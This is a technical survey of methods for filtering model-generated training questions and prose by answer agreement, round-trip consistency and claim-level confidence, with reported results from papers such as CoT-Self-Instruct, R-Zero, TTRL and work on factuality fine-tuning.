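Training on majority answers doesn't always narrow a model's outputs in this way. After one round of CANON, pass@32 for Qwen3-4B-Instruct rose from 85.5% to 90.4% on the AMC problems and from 46.7% to 63.3% on AIME 2025, though the AIME gain is only five problems. A second round added at most a point of accuracy, and a third reversed the gain.

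*What pass@k Cannot Measure* (2026) reports that researchers still disagree about which kinds of training reduce variety. It cites work in which a model trained on its own samples had a lower pass@16 than one trained by reinforcement learning, even though it chose individual tokens more randomly. It also warns that a higher pass@k doesn't prove that a model has kept all its earlier ways of reaching a correct answer, and recommends comparing the trained model with its starting version on other measures, such as the number of different answers it gives.

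## Discarding generated questions without a stable answer

The filters in the previous section worked mostly on questions that people had written, so only the answers were in doubt. When a model writes the questions too, some are ambiguous, some leave out information needed to solve them, and some come with a wrong answer. Suppose a developer asks a model for new problems like the pencil problem, has it record an answer with each one, and samples ten fresh solutions to every question. The last two columns show the decisions of two common filters.

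| Generated question | Answer written with it | Ten fresh answers | At least 50% agreement | Answer-Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The pencil problem with the right answer | 14 | 14 eight times, 16 twice | Keep | Keep |
| The pencil problem with a wrong answer | 16 | 14 eight times, 16 twice | Keep | Discard |
| "Two teachers keep 18 pencils" (18 in all, or 18 each?) | 14 | 12 four times, 14 three times, 16 three times | Discard | Discard |
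| A harder problem, sound and with the right answer | 20 | 20 four times, six different wrong answers | Discard | Keep |
| The number of pencils per box is missing | 6 | 6 eight times, 14 twice | Keep | Keep |

The last question passes both filters even though nobody can solve it. If the model usually treats a box as holding a dozen pencils, it will do so both when writing the question and when answering it.

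### Minimum agreement and Answer-Consistency

The simplest test is a minimum agreement rate, the same threshold as in the previous section. The majority answer can also replace the answer written with the question, which would fix the second question in the table.

In *SAND-Math* (2025), a teacher model solves each generated mathematics question several times, and the question stays only if all the final answers are identical. Of 23,437 questions, 17,578 (75%) passed. This rule becomes stricter with every extra sample. If a model gives its usual answer 90% of the time, four samples all give that answer in 66% of cases, and eight samples do so in 43%. With a 50% threshold, extra samples mainly make the estimate of the agreement rate more precise.

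Yu, Lanchantin and colleagues (2025), in *CoT-Self-Instruct*, proposed Answer-Consistency, which also uses the answer written with the question:

1. The model reads two existing questions, reasons about a new one of similar difficulty, writes it and solves it.
2. In separate runs, the model sees only the new question and answers it several times.
3. The program keeps the question if the majority of the fresh answers matches the written one.

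A model that writes a problem can work out the answer as it goes, which may be easier than solving the finished problem. For instance, it could decide that each class gets 14 pencils and work backwards to the number of boxes. The answer written with the question therefore adds some information that later solutions lack. It also lets the filter keep a hard question whose correct answer wins with only 40% of the votes. But the same model writes and solves the problem, so the filter won't catch a mistake the model makes both times.

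### What the filters added in CoT-Self-Instruct

Yu and colleagues started from 893 questions with short, checkable answers, taken from s1k, a collection of hard reasoning questions. Qwen3-4B generated 5,000 new questions and their answers. They then trained a different version of the model, Qwen3-4B-Base, by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for reaching the recorded answer. They tested it on four benchmarks and averaged the results over 16 solutions per problem.

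| Training questions | Number | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | AMC 2023 | GPQA Diamond | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 67.4% | 10.6% | 42.0% | 24.2% | 36.1% |
| The 893 original questions | 893 | 68.6% | 18.5% | 51.3% | 40.1% | 44.6% |
| Generated, no filter | 5,000 | 84.9% | 20.4% | 62.2% | 44.4% | 53.0% |
| At least 50% agreement | 4,034 | 85.2% | 22.5% | 67.8% | 44.9% | 55.1% |
| Reward-model filter | 2,419 | 85.7% | 24.4% | 70.5% | 44.4% | 56.2% |
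| Answer-Consistency | 2,926 | 86.5% | 24.6% | 72.3% | 45.5% | 57.2% |
| Answer-Consistency, more data | 10,000 | 86.7% | 26.7% | 73.8% | 47.4% | 58.7% |

Answer-Consistency discarded 41% of the generated questions and still raised the average benchmark score by 4.2 points. However, most of the improvement over the original 893 questions came from having the model reason while it wrote new ones, before any filtering. More than half of the filter's gain came from AMC 2023, which has only a few dozen contest problems but counts as much in the average as MATH-500, which has 500.

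The filters also helped when every training set had 893 questions. Accuracy was 50.9% without a filter and 54.2% with Answer-Consistency. The agreement and reward-model filters scored 52.7% and 53.1%, but two tables in the paper differ on which filter got which score. Answer-Consistency beat them by only 1.1 and 1.5 points.

The reward-model filter replaces agreement with scores from a separate model with 70 billion parameters. This model scores several responses to each question, and the lowest score becomes the question's score. The filter keeps roughly the higher-scoring half of the questions. It came within a point of Answer-Consistency, but it needs a reward model many times larger than the model that wrote the data. It also works for open-ended requests, such as writing a story, which have no short answer to compare.

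The number of questions that pass Answer-Consistency depends heavily on the quality of the written answers. When Yu and colleagues had the model write both question and answer without reasoning, only 646 of 5,000 passed. Training on those 646 gave an average accuracy of 45.1%, compared with 42.7% for all 5,000. An agreement filter kept 3,369 of the same questions, but training on them gave only 43.2%, probably because many sound questions still had wrong answers. In a related run, the model wrote questions without reasoning but reasoned when it answered them, and accuracy was 49.5% with no filter, which suggests that the answers were a bigger problem than the questions.

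Agreement filtering was less reliable when the weaker Qwen3-4B-Base supplied the answers. It raised the average from 42.5% to 44.6% on one set of questions but lowered it from 42.2% to 41.5% on another.

### Recovering the source of a question

Developers who generate questions from existing text can also check the questions against that text. Alberti, Andor and colleagues (2019) did this in *Synthetic QA Corpora Generation with Roundtrip Consistency* for models that answer a question by marking a few words in a passage. One of their passages reports that Boston played in the first modern World Series in 1903.

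1. One model picks a possible answer from the passage, here "1903".
2. A second model reads the passage and the answer and writes a question, "when did the red sox first go to the world series".
3. A third model reads the passage and the question, without the answer, and marks its own answer.
4. The program keeps the example if the two answers match.

Unlike a vote, this test needs only one fresh answer, because the original answer serves as the second opinion.

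From 8 million passages, one set of models produced 2.4 million examples that passed (30%) and another produced 3.2 million (40%). Alberti and colleagues also read a small sample by hand and found that 39% of 46 passing examples were correct, compared with 16% of 44 failing ones. If these rates held for all the examples, the test would have raised the share of correct ones from roughly a quarter to 39%, so most of what it kept would still have been wrong. It would also have discarded between 38% and 49% of the correct examples.

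Alberti and colleagues used the generated questions only for a first stage of training, then fine-tuned on human-written ones. This raised the share of exactly right answers on SQuAD2, a reading test based on Wikipedia, from 78.7% to 81.2%. Models trained on filtered examples did better than models trained on unfiltered ones.

*Training Question Answering Models From Synthetic Data* (2020) later confirmed that round-trip filtering helps but also wastes good data. It improved exact matches by 7.2 points when a model had chosen the answers, but it also discarded questions built on good answers that people had supplied. The remedy was to generate two questions for each answer and filter them separately. If a good answer survives with one question 60% of the time, it survives with at least one of two independent questions 84% of the time. In the experiments, adding the second question improved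 results by about one point.

*Improved Synthetic Training for Reading Comprehension* (2020) recommends a checker that is different from, and preferably stronger than, the model being trained, which makes the two less likely to share a mistake. *End-to-End QA on COVID-19* (2020) replaces the answer match with a score for how confidently the checker can find any answer in the passage, and sets the threshold using questions with known answers. This score can detect an unanswerable question but would miss a clear question paired with the wrong answer.

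Dai, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *PROMPTAGATOR*, adapted the idea to search engines, where the program has to recover a passage instead of an answer. They gave a large language model up to eight examples of a search task and had it write eight queries for each of up to a million passages. They trained a first search model on all the resulting query-passage pairs, then ran each query through this model and kept the query only if its source passage ranked first.

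Filtering improved search quality on eight of eleven datasets, by 2.5 points on average on a 100-point scale. It hurt results on some others, including the two with the fewest generated queries, perhaps because the search model overfitted the little data that remained. Dai and colleagues read the discarded pairs and found that most of the queries were too general or contained invented details. The filter had also removed some valid but difficult queries because the first search model ranked other passages higher. Dai and colleagues suggest letting the required rank vary between queries.

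Developers sometimes discard valid questions on purpose. *S³-R1* (2026) trains a model to answer questions using a simple keyword search. A generator answers each new question twice, once from the source text and once from the documents the search finds, and the question is kept if the two answers share enough words. A valid question can fail this test because the search doesn't find the right document. The model being trained must use the same search, so it could not have answered that question either.

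Round trips also work for code. For Phi-4, Microsoft's 14-billion-parameter model of 2024, developers had a model write instructions for existing pieces of code and then regenerate code from the instructions. They kept only pairs in which the regenerated code closely matched the original (Abdin, Aneja and colleagues, 2024, *Phi-4 Technical Report*).

### Broken questions and difficult questions

In the table at the start of this section, the question about two teachers and the harder problem both have an agreement rate of 40%. The teacher question is flawed because 12 and 14 are both reasonable answers, while the harder problem is sound but the model gets it wrong most of the time. A filter based only on the agreement rate would treat them the same, and drawing more samples would only measure that rate more precisely. The pattern of votes helps a little, since a question with two clear readings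 tends to produce two large groups of matching answers. But a common mistake on a sound question also produces two large groups, as with 14 and 16 in the original pencil problem.

An agreement filter can discard more sound questions than broken ones. Suppose that out of 1,000 generated questions, 700 are sound and easy, 200 are sound and hard, and 100 are broken, and that 95%, 40% and 30% of these groups, respectively, pass the agreement threshold. The filter removes 70 broken questions and 155 sound ones, of which 120 are hard. The share of broken questions falls from 10% to about 4%, and the share of hard questions among the sound ones falls from about 22% to 11%.

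*FLAMES* (2025) shows how large this loss can be with a related filter, which labels each problem as solvable or unsolvable without counting votes. The filter rejected 30% of the 500 human-written problems in MATH-500, with the share rising from 14% at the easiest level to 49% at the hardest. Training on synthetic problems that passed this filter worked no better than training on problems selected by simpler quality checks.

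Broken questions may also do less harm than expected. *SPARQ* (2025) ranks generated problems as more valuable the less often a model solves them. To check validity, a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, solved the problems again, and a problem counted as valid if Gemini's answer matched the recorded one. Harder problems failed this check more often, yet training on them did not lower performance. Filtering for hard problems helped slightly with a smaller dataset and hurt slightly with a larger one. Like other agreement tests, this check can reject a sound problem, because Gemini may fail to solve it.

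Adding a second model of different strength makes it easier to tell hard questions from broken ones. If a strong model answers a question consistently and a weak one doesn't, the question is probably sound but hard for the weak model. If even the strong model's answers vary widely, the question is more likely to be broken. *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025) describes a similar filter for questions without a known answer. It uses a strong model's most common answer as the label and measures difficulty by the share of a weaker model's answers that match it. The developers used this filter to select questions at the limit of what Phi-4 could do.

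*The Tasteful Agent* (2026) separates easy questions from undecidable ones by changing what the judges can see. Its questions concern decisions made during long tasks, with two candidate answers each. Four judges first see only the two candidates, and if all four choose correctly, the question is trivial. They then see the full record of the task, and the question stays only if all four choose the labeled candidate. Of 4,657 possible questions, 1,809 met the generator's own quality rules, 729 of those were not trivial, and 502 also passed the second test. The second test also removes questions that are decidable but too hard for one of the judges, which matters less for a benchmark than for training data.

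### Why some pipelines discard unanimous questions

A question that every sample answers the same way is the safest by the tests so far, but many developers discard it because a model learns little from a question it already answers reliably. In the type of reinforcement learning that Yu and colleagues used, each solution's score depends on how far its reward is above or below the average for the same question. If seven of ten solutions receive a reward of 1 and three receive 0, the average is 0.7, so training makes solutions like the seven more likely and solutions like the three less likely. If all ten receive 1, or all ten receive 0, no solution differs from the average and the question has no such effect.

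On mathematics questions, the majority answer is most often right when agreement is high. A developer who sets an upper limit on agreement to remove unanimous questions therefore loses the most reliable labels but keeps more useful questions. The upper limit also removes some questions that the model consistently answers wrong, which no lower limit would remove.

The table compares the rules in several published pipelines.

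| Pipeline | Who wrote the questions | Rule | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| *SAND-Math* | A model | Keep only if all answers agree | 17,578 of 23,437 |
| Yu and colleagues, agreement filter | A model | Keep if at least 50% agree | 4,034 of 5,000 |
| Yu and colleagues, Answer-Consistency | A model | Keep if the majority matches the written answer | 2,926 of 5,000 |
| Phi-4 | Mostly people | Discard if all answers agree or none do | Not reported |
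| OpenMathReasoning | People, partly rewritten by a model | No minimum reported | 540,000 |
| R-Zero | A model | Keep if 3 to 7 of 10 agree | Not reported |

*SAND-Math* keeps questions whose sampled answers all agree, while the Phi-4 developers discard them. Both rules can make sense, depending on which model produces the answers. In *SAND-Math*, a teacher model produces them, and a question that a strong teacher always answers the same way can still be hard for a student. If the model being trained produces the answers, unanimity means that it has little left to learn from the question.

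For Phi-4, Abdin and colleagues collected questions from websites and forums, and they found questions written by people much more effective for training than synthetic ones. They took total agreement among the answers as a sign that a question was too easy, and total disagreement as a sign that it was too hard or ambiguous, without trying to determine which. They then used the most frequent answer as the label. One of them explained on a Hugging Face discussion page that voting mainly suits mathematics and science questions, because another model can extract a final answer from each response.

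*V-Rubrics* (2026), which trains models on questions about images, scores each question by the number of correct answers in eight attempts. It discards questions that score 8 but keeps those that score 0, which make up 36% of the final 50,248 questions. It can identify questions that score 0 because they come with recorded answers. Without recorded answers, the majority answer becomes the label and always matches at least one attempt, so a developer cannot tell when every attempt is wrong.

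### OpenMathReasoning

OpenMathReasoning, one of the largest open datasets, depends on majority answers but doesn't require a minimum agreement rate. In *AIMO-2 Winning Solution*, Moshkov, Hanley and colleagues (2025) describe building it from a mathematics forum and using it to win a contest for AI models. A language model extracted problems from the posts, removed invalid ones, and rewrote 260,000 proof problems as questions with a final answer. This rewriting can introduce ambiguity or remove a necessary condition.

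The program extracted an answer from the forum for 190,000 of the final 540,000 problems. For the other 350,000, or 65%, the most common answer among the sampled solutions became the label. Two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, wrote up to 32 solutions per problem, and the developers removed those that did not reach the expected answer. This reduced 5.2 million solutions to 3.2 million.

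The filter removes only the solutions that disagree with a problem's most common answer, so a broken problem stays in the data with its other solutions. Moshkov and colleagues don't report how often the majority answers were correct, but any remaining errors didn't prevent the trained models from being among the best of their size.

When Yu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 10,000 OpenMathReasoning questions, it averaged 47.5%, less than when they trained it on 5,000 unfiltered questions from their own method. This is only weak evidence of bad labels, because the forum problems may have been too hard for a small model, especially as its solutions were limited to 4,096 tokens during training.

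### R-Zero and the decline of its labels

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, built a system that uses no outside questions at all. It trains two copies of the same model, a Challenger that writes mathematics questions and a Solver that answers them. For each question, the Solver gives ten answers. If p̂ is the share that match the majority answer, the Challenger's reward is

1 − 2|p̂ − ½|

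minus a penalty for repeating similar questions. A question on which half of the answers agree earns the full reward of 1, an eight-to-two split earns 0.4, and a unanimous question earns nothing. The reasoning is that a model learns fastest from questions it gets right about half of the time, where rewards vary most.

After each round of training in R-Zero, the Challenger writes 8,000 questions. R-Zero keeps those on which three to seven of the Solver's ten answers agree, and the Solver trains on them with its own majority answers as labels. The Challenger's prompt also requires a final answer, but R-Zero does not compare that answer with the majority answer.

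This reward cannot separate broken questions from difficult ones either, and here the flaw also affects which questions the Challenger learns to write. An ambiguous question with two equally natural readings would earn the full reward. The measured accuracy of the labels fell from round to round. The table shows this accuracy for Qwen3-4B-Base, as judged by two outside models, along with the Solver's average score on seven mathematics tests.

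| Round | Labels right, judged by GPT-4o | Labels right, judged by Gemini | Solver's average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | – | 42.6 |
| 1 | 79% | 71.0% | 48.1 |
| 2 | 69% | 56.2% | 48.4 |
| 3 | 63% | 48.8% | 49.1 |
| 4 | – | 42.2% | 46.5 |

The two judges differ by up to 14 points, so neither column is exact. A judge's own mistakes on harder questions would also lower the figures, and the questions did get harder. According to GPT-4o, the first-round Solver got 59% of first-round questions right but only 47% of third-round questions.

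The Solver still improved slightly when about half of its labels were wrong, then got worse in the fourth round. Wrong labels can't fully explain the decline, because a smaller, 0.6-billion-parameter model was already getting worse after the first round, when 71% of its labels were right. Huang and colleagues suggest that models also lose variety when they train only on their own output.

Removing the agreement limits lowered the Solver's average on mathematics from 49.1 to 47.4 and on general reasoning from 31.2 to 26.7. The experiment removed both limits at once, so it doesn't show whether the gain came from discarding unstable questions or easy ones.

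Using one model for both roles made the labels less accurate. Label accuracy fell from 63.4% in the first round to 32.6% in the third, compared with a fall from 71.0% to 48.8% with two separate models. With one model, the Solver's score also began to fall after the first round. Huang and colleagues suspect that a model becomes overconfident when it answers questions it has learned to write. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) describes a successor that shows the Challenger a few human-written examples and selects questions of medium difficulty from both generated and human-written ones.

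## Removing hallucinated or inconsistent free text before training

Developers also train models on generated prose, such as biographies and medical explanations. A passage can mix true and false statements, so a filter has to measure agreement on each claim separately.

### Scoring a biography claim by claim

The scoring resembles the method that Farquhar and colleagues used to find false claims in biographies written by GPT-4. A program splits the passage into individual claims, turns each claim into a question and samples new answers without showing the model the passage. The simplest score for a claim is the share of answers that match it.

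An ambiguous question can produce inconsistent answers even when the model has learned the fact. "What does Yo-Yo Ma play?" could draw answers about sport as well as music, while "What instrument does Yo-Yo Ma play?" limits the answers to instruments.

Suppose a model writes a biography of a little-known chemist, and the program samples 20 answers to each question. The last column shows what a fact-checker would find, which is not available to the program.

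| Claim | Question | Matching answers | True? |
|---|---|---|---|
| She was a chemist | What was her profession? | 20 | Yes |
| She was born in Leeds | Where was she born? | 18 | Yes |
| She studied in Manchester | Where did she study? | 17 | No |
| She published her first paper in 1958 | When did she publish her first paper? | 5 | Yes |
| She won a medal in 1972 | When did she win a medal? | 4 | No |

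Developers can use these scores in three ways.

With a threshold of 50%, the program deletes the last two claims (the false medal date and the true publication date), and a model joins the other three into a new passage. Two of those three are true, compared with three of the original five. The Manchester error stays because the model nearly always makes it.

A filter can drop a whole passage if its average score falls below a threshold. The biography's five scores average 0.64, so a threshold of 0.7 would discard all of it, including its three true claims, and a threshold of 0.6 would keep all five claims.

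A second biography from the same prompt can form a preference pair with the first. Suppose it repeats the first three claims but ends with "She worked in England" (19 matches) and "She published research" (20 matches). It averages 0.94, so it becomes the preferred example. Training on the pair then discourages the true publication date as much as the false medal date. Both biographies contain the Manchester error, so the comparison doesn't discourage it.

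### Sampled agreement compared with Wikipedia

In *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (2024, first circulated in 2023), Tian, Mitchell and colleagues used preference pairs. They sampled ten short biographies of each of 288 people, and six answers to each of six questions about each of 150 medical conditions. They ranked the responses to each prompt in two ways. The reference-based score was the share of a response's claims that a fact-checking model judged Wikipedia to support. The sampling-based score used 20 new answers per question from Llama-1-7B and no reference text.

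Unlike the share of matching answers, their sampling-based score depends only on how far the new answers agree with each other, not on what the passage claimed. Suppose the 20 answers about the medal were 1968 twelve times, 1972 four times and 1970 four times. Only 20% match the claim, but "maximum confidence" is the share of the largest group, 60%. "Expected confidence" is the sum of the squared shares, 0.6² + 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.44. Both scores favour biographies that stick to topics the model is sure about, even if a particular biography gets them wrong.

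The table gives the average numbers of correct and incorrect facts per response after training.

| Training | Biographies, Llama-1 | Biographies, Llama-2 | Medical, Llama-1 | Medical, Llama-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 13.5 / 6.5 | 13.5 / 6.5 | 10.0 / 6.9 | 10.7 / 6.2 |
| Pairs ranked by Wikipedia | 14.5 / 3.7 | 19.3 / 2.8 | 12.6 / 4.2 | 13.3 / 3.0 |
| Pairs ranked by maximum confidence | 9.7 / 2.4 | 11.7 / 3.5 | 11.5 / 5.6 | 12.9 / 5.3 |
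| Pairs ranked by expected confidence | 10.8 / 3.3 | 12.7 / 3.7 | 11.5 / 6.6 | 12.8 / 5.2 |

In Llama-1's biographies, 81.9% of facts were correct after training on maximum confidence, the sampled-agreement score, and 81.2% after training on the Wikipedia-based score. The model trained on sampled agreement reached this share by writing less, with errors falling by 63% and correct facts by 28%. Training with Wikipedia reduced errors while slightly increasing the number of correct facts. On medical questions, sampled agreement also increased the number of correct facts, though it removed far fewer errors than Wikipedia did. The comparison somewhat favours the Wikipedia-based score, because Tian and colleagues used the same procedure to evaluate the results.

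The gains were smaller for Llama-2-Chat, which Meta had already trained on human preferences. On medical questions, maximum confidence raised the number of correct facts per response from 9.6 to 12.6, but also the number of errors from 6.7 to 7.2.

### Agreement across whole responses

Chen, Thirukovalluru and colleagues (2025), in *Atomic Consistency Preference Optimization for Long-Form Question Answering*, compare sentences across responses without using questions. They sample 30 responses to a prompt, treat each sentence as one fact and group sentences with similar meanings. A response gains one point for each sentence in a group of at least two and loses one point for every other sentence. The highest- and lowest-scoring responses form the preference pair. Grouping takes 3.3 seconds per prompt, compared with about 23 minutes when GPT-4 extracts and checks the facts.

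The table shows results on LongFact, a set of questions that call for long factual answers, and BioGen, a set of biographies. The values in the last two columns are the average share of correct claims multiplied by the average number of claims, so they are approximate.

| Model and test | Share correct | Correct claims | Wrong claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, LongFact | 79.8% → 82.1% | 97 → 118 | 24 → 26 |
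| Llama-3-8B, BioGen | 55.9% → 58.0% | 34 → 39 | 27 → 29 |
| Phi-3-mini, LongFact | 78.0% → 84.6% | 70 → 60 | 20 → 11 |
| Phi-3-mini, BioGen | 41.7% → 51.8% | 37 → 35 | 52 → 32 |

Llama-3's responses became more informative and contained slightly more errors, while Phi-3's became more cautious. Phi-3's samples agreed less often, so its longer responses received more penalties and its shorter ones tended to score higher. In three of the four cases, the method beat FactAlign, which trains on claims checked against Wikipedia.

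A second round of training made Phi-3's responses agree more with each other, but its share of correct claims on BioGen fell from 51.8% to 48.2%. Chen and colleagues suspect overfitting.

### Accuracy or caution

A model can raise its share of correct claims by saying less. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) separates this effect from real selection with a control that deletes claims at random. Small models wrote ten texts about each subject, a program deleted some claims, and another model merged the rest. If no claims survived, a refusal replaced the text. One filter kept claims that Wikipedia supported. Another relied on a probe trained on the model's internal values rather than on agreement between samples. All the filters kept the same number of claims per text. The table shows how Mistral-7B then wrote biographies of new people.

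| Training data | Share correct | Claims per biography | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 29.6% | 63.1 | 1.2% |
| Random claims | 53.4% | 12.5 | 28.5% |
| Claims supported by Wikipedia | 69.5% | 11.2 | 27.6% |
| Claims accepted by the probe | 76.6% | 10.5 | 29.3% |

About half of the probe's 47-point gain also appeared with random deletion, so that half probably came from shorter texts and more refusals. The other half depended on which claims the filter kept. The number of correct claims per biography fell from about 19 to 8, so the model became more selective, with no evidence that it had learned more facts. On medical definitions, random deletion produced only about a fifth of Mistral's gain. When Chen and colleagues trained Phi-3 to prefer the shortest response, it made only 10.6 claims per biography, but the share that were correct stayed about the same, at 42.8%.

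Selective omission works best when the developer knows which claims are false. *High Accuracy, Less Talk (HALT)* (2025) uses ground truth to delete wrong fragments from a model's responses or replace them with "Unsure from Here". At its strictest setting, Llama3-70B's correctness rose from 51% to 87%, while its responses kept 53% of their completeness. If completeness counts fragments, a response with 100 fragments, 51 of them correct, would shrink to 53, about 46 of them correct. The model would lose only about five correct fragments, but an agreement filter has no ground truth for identifying the wrong ones.

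In *Only Say What You Know*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) used web searches to label each step of a model's reasoning as reliable or unreliable, then had GPT-5 rewrite the answer without the unreliable content. Across 1,000 answers, this raised the average share of supported claims from 67.8% to 79.8%. They trained models on the labeled reasoning and rewritten answers, then tested them with a score that combines the share of correct claims with their number, so a refusal scores zero. Qwen3-8B's score rose from 65.6 to 69.1. Training the same model to abstain when it was likely to be wrong lowered its score to 30.2.

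Few evaluations count omissions in this way. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) explains that most factuality scores measure precision, the share of stated claims that are true, because it is hard to list every fact an answer should contain. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tries to account for omissions with a checklist of verified facts that the base model can express, and rewards the model for including them.

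### True facts that the model recalls badly

Discarding a true claim because the model rarely repeats it makes the training text less informative but may still help the model. *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction* (2024) reports that fine-tuning a model on true facts it has stored poorly makes it get some questions wrong that it could otherwise answer correctly. Such training may teach the model to state details whether or not it remembers them. The Mistral biographies fit this explanation. Training on text from Wikipedia gave 54.9% correct claims, compared with 76.6% for training on the model's own filtered text. Across models and subjects, the probe's advantage over the Wikipedia filter was generally largest for the rarest subjects.

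Removing uncertain claims from training data can make a model less helpful. Wu, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Helpfulness-Truthfulness Trade-Off with Uncertainty-Aware Instruction Fine-Tuning*, removed the claims that Llama-3.1-8B was unsure about from human-written training answers. The trained model was more truthful, but GPT-4o rated its answers as less helpful. They also tried leaving the answers intact and adding a list of the uncertain claims at the end. Models trained this way stayed as helpful but were barely better than chance at listing the claims that were wrong, with a balanced accuracy of 50% to 55%. The best possible threshold on their uncertainty measure, which uses token probabilities, reached only about 62%.

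Filtering can also remove the examples that would teach a model to express doubt. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) trained Gemma 3 4B, a small model, to state its confidence based on how much its answers agreed across ten samples. A majority-answer filter left almost only high-confidence examples, and the training failed. Without the filter, the model's stated confidence helped separate right from wrong answers on new questions, but it was always either 5% or 95%, and accuracy on trivia questions fell by 7.5 points.

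### Contradictions within one output

Some filters check a single output for contradictions, which requires no extra samples. In *On Domain-Adaptive Post-Training for Multimodal Large Language Models*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2024) had a model write questions about medical, food and satellite images, each with a short answer and a longer explanation. A second model compared the short answer with the explanation. They discarded the question if the two conflicted or if the question was too open-ended for the comparison. For the remaining questions, they joined the explanation and the short answer into one response.

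Before filtering, 64% of the short answers to the biomedical questions were accurate, but the two answers were consistent for only 30% of the questions. The filter must therefore have discarded more than half of the questions with a correct short answer. Of the combined responses that passed, 75% were accurate. For the food questions, accuracy rose from 77% to 84%.

The model trained on the filtered biomedical data averaged 58.3 on biomedical tests, compared with 44.4 when trained on unfiltered explanations and 31.2 when trained on unfiltered short answers. The filter explains only part of this difference, because the filtered responses contained both an explanation and a conclusion, while each unfiltered set had only one.

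A text can also contradict its label. *Atla Selene Mini* (2025) describes training a judge model on critiques that another model wrote to support both correct judgments and deliberately wrong ones. The critique contradicted the assigned judgment in 0.8% of the correct cases and 23.7% of the wrong ones. A contradiction is therefore a strong sign that the judgment is wrong, but a consistent critique is only weak evidence that it is right, because the model also wrote one for about three-quarters of the wrong judgments.

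### Measuring what a filter removes

Chang, Mao and Qi (2026), in *PADMÉ*, checked their filter by hand in enough detail to show its drawbacks. They generate pairs of customer-service conversations to test models that grade such conversations, not for training. A program tells an agent to perform better in one conversation than in the other, for example by being friendlier, and this instruction serves as the label. The agent may not follow the instruction well, so two judge models compare the conversations without seeing the label. The program discards the pair if either judge disagrees with the label.

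Three people judged each of 150 pairs. The table compares the labels with their majority choice.

| Pairs | Number | Label matches people | Label conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before filtering | 150 | 110 | 40 |
| Discarded by the first judge | 36 | 14 | 22 |
| Discarded by the second judge | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| Kept | 104 | 88 | 16 |

Filtering raised the labels' agreement with the human majority from 73.3% to 84.6%. It removed 24 of the 40 wrong labels, but also 22 of the 110 right ones, or 20%. Nearly all the improvement came from the first judge, which alone raised agreement to 84.2%. The second judge removed two more wrong labels and eight more right ones. The human majority is an imperfect standard, since all three people agreed on only 51% of the pairs.

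The filter also changed the mix of topics. About 70% of the generated pairs about friendliness passed, compared with 52% of those about clarity. Chang and colleagues regenerated rejected pairs up to twice, which left the final dataset fairly balanced, with 355 pairs about friendliness and 316 about clarity.

Developers can audit a filter for training text in the same way, as long as they also check some of what it discards. Suppose a filter keeps 7,000 of 10,000 claims, and a person checks 100 random claims from each group against outside sources, without knowing which ones the filter kept. They find that 92 of the kept claims and 40 of the discarded ones are true.

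- **Errors among kept claims.** The estimate is 8%, but with 100 checked claims the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 15%. Even if the checker found no errors, a rate of 3% would still be plausible.
- **True claims lost.** The filter kept about 7,000 × 0.92 = 6,440 true claims and discarded 3,000 × 0.40 = 1,200, so it lost 1,200 out of 7,640, or 16%.
- **Change in topic mix.** The developer compares the share of each topic before and after filtering, then compares how often true claims pass in each topic. If true claims about obscure people pass less often than true claims about famous ones, the filter is selecting for fame as well as truth.

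*FaithLens* (2025), which trains a model to detect unsupported statements, adds a separate check for diversity because its filters for correct labels and good explanations could leave too many examples of the same kind.

Hand-checking is slow but affordable for small batches. Tian and colleagues cite a project in which professional fact-checkers took about nine minutes per biography, and checking 505 biographies cost about $2,000. At those rates, checking 200 would take 30 hours and cost about $800. Part of that budget should go to checking claims on which every sample agreed, because no agreement threshold can remove the errors among them.

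## Reinforcement learning on the model's own majority answer

An agreement filter selects data before training begins. Developers can also take the vote during training and reward the solutions that reach the majority answer, which makes those solutions more probable. In *TTRL*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) called this Test-Time Reinforcement Learning and used it on test questions. R-Zero uses the same kind of reward on questions that a model writes.

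### The training loop

For each question, the program

1. samples 64 solutions from the model,
2. takes the majority answer as the pseudo-label,
3. keeps 32 of the solutions and gives each a reward of 1 if its final answer matches the pseudo-label and 0 if it doesn't,
4. updates the model so that the rewarded solutions become more probable,
5. returns to the question later and takes a new vote with the updated model.

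In reinforcement learning, the majority labels can change with every pass over the problems, whereas offline training on majority solutions fixes them for a whole round. Zuo and colleagues trained the model on the 30 AIME 2024 problems for 80 passes without showing it the correct answers, then measured its accuracy on the same problems. The table gives single-sample accuracy before and after training. The Qwen2.5-Math models specialise in mathematics.

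| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 7.7% → 15.8% | 28.6% → 48.9% | 32.7% → 73.0% | 24.9% → 26.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9% → 40.2% | 35.6% → 68.1% | 46.7% → 83.4% | 29.1% → 27.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9% → 24.0% | 32.6% → 59.3% | 55.8% → 83.2% | 33.2% → 37.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 4.6% → 10.0% | 23.3% → 32.3% | 48.6% → 63.7% | 30.8% → 34.1% |
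| Qwen3-8B, reasoning off | 26.9% → 46.7% | 57.8% → 69.1% | 82.3% → 89.3% | 48.1% → 53.0% |

The models probably learned less mathematics than the largest gains suggest. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B solved only 25.9% of the easiest MATH-500 problems and 22.3% of the hardest, so difficulty was not its main obstacle. Its solutions to the easiest problems averaged 2,339 tokens, with a limit of 3,072. Training cut that average to 624 tokens and raised accuracy on these problems to 71.2%. Much of that gain may come from finishing the solution and stating an answer in the right format. When Wang, Wang and colleagues applied the same reward to the instruction-tuned version of this model, its MATH-500 accuracy rose only from 73.2% to 77.9%.

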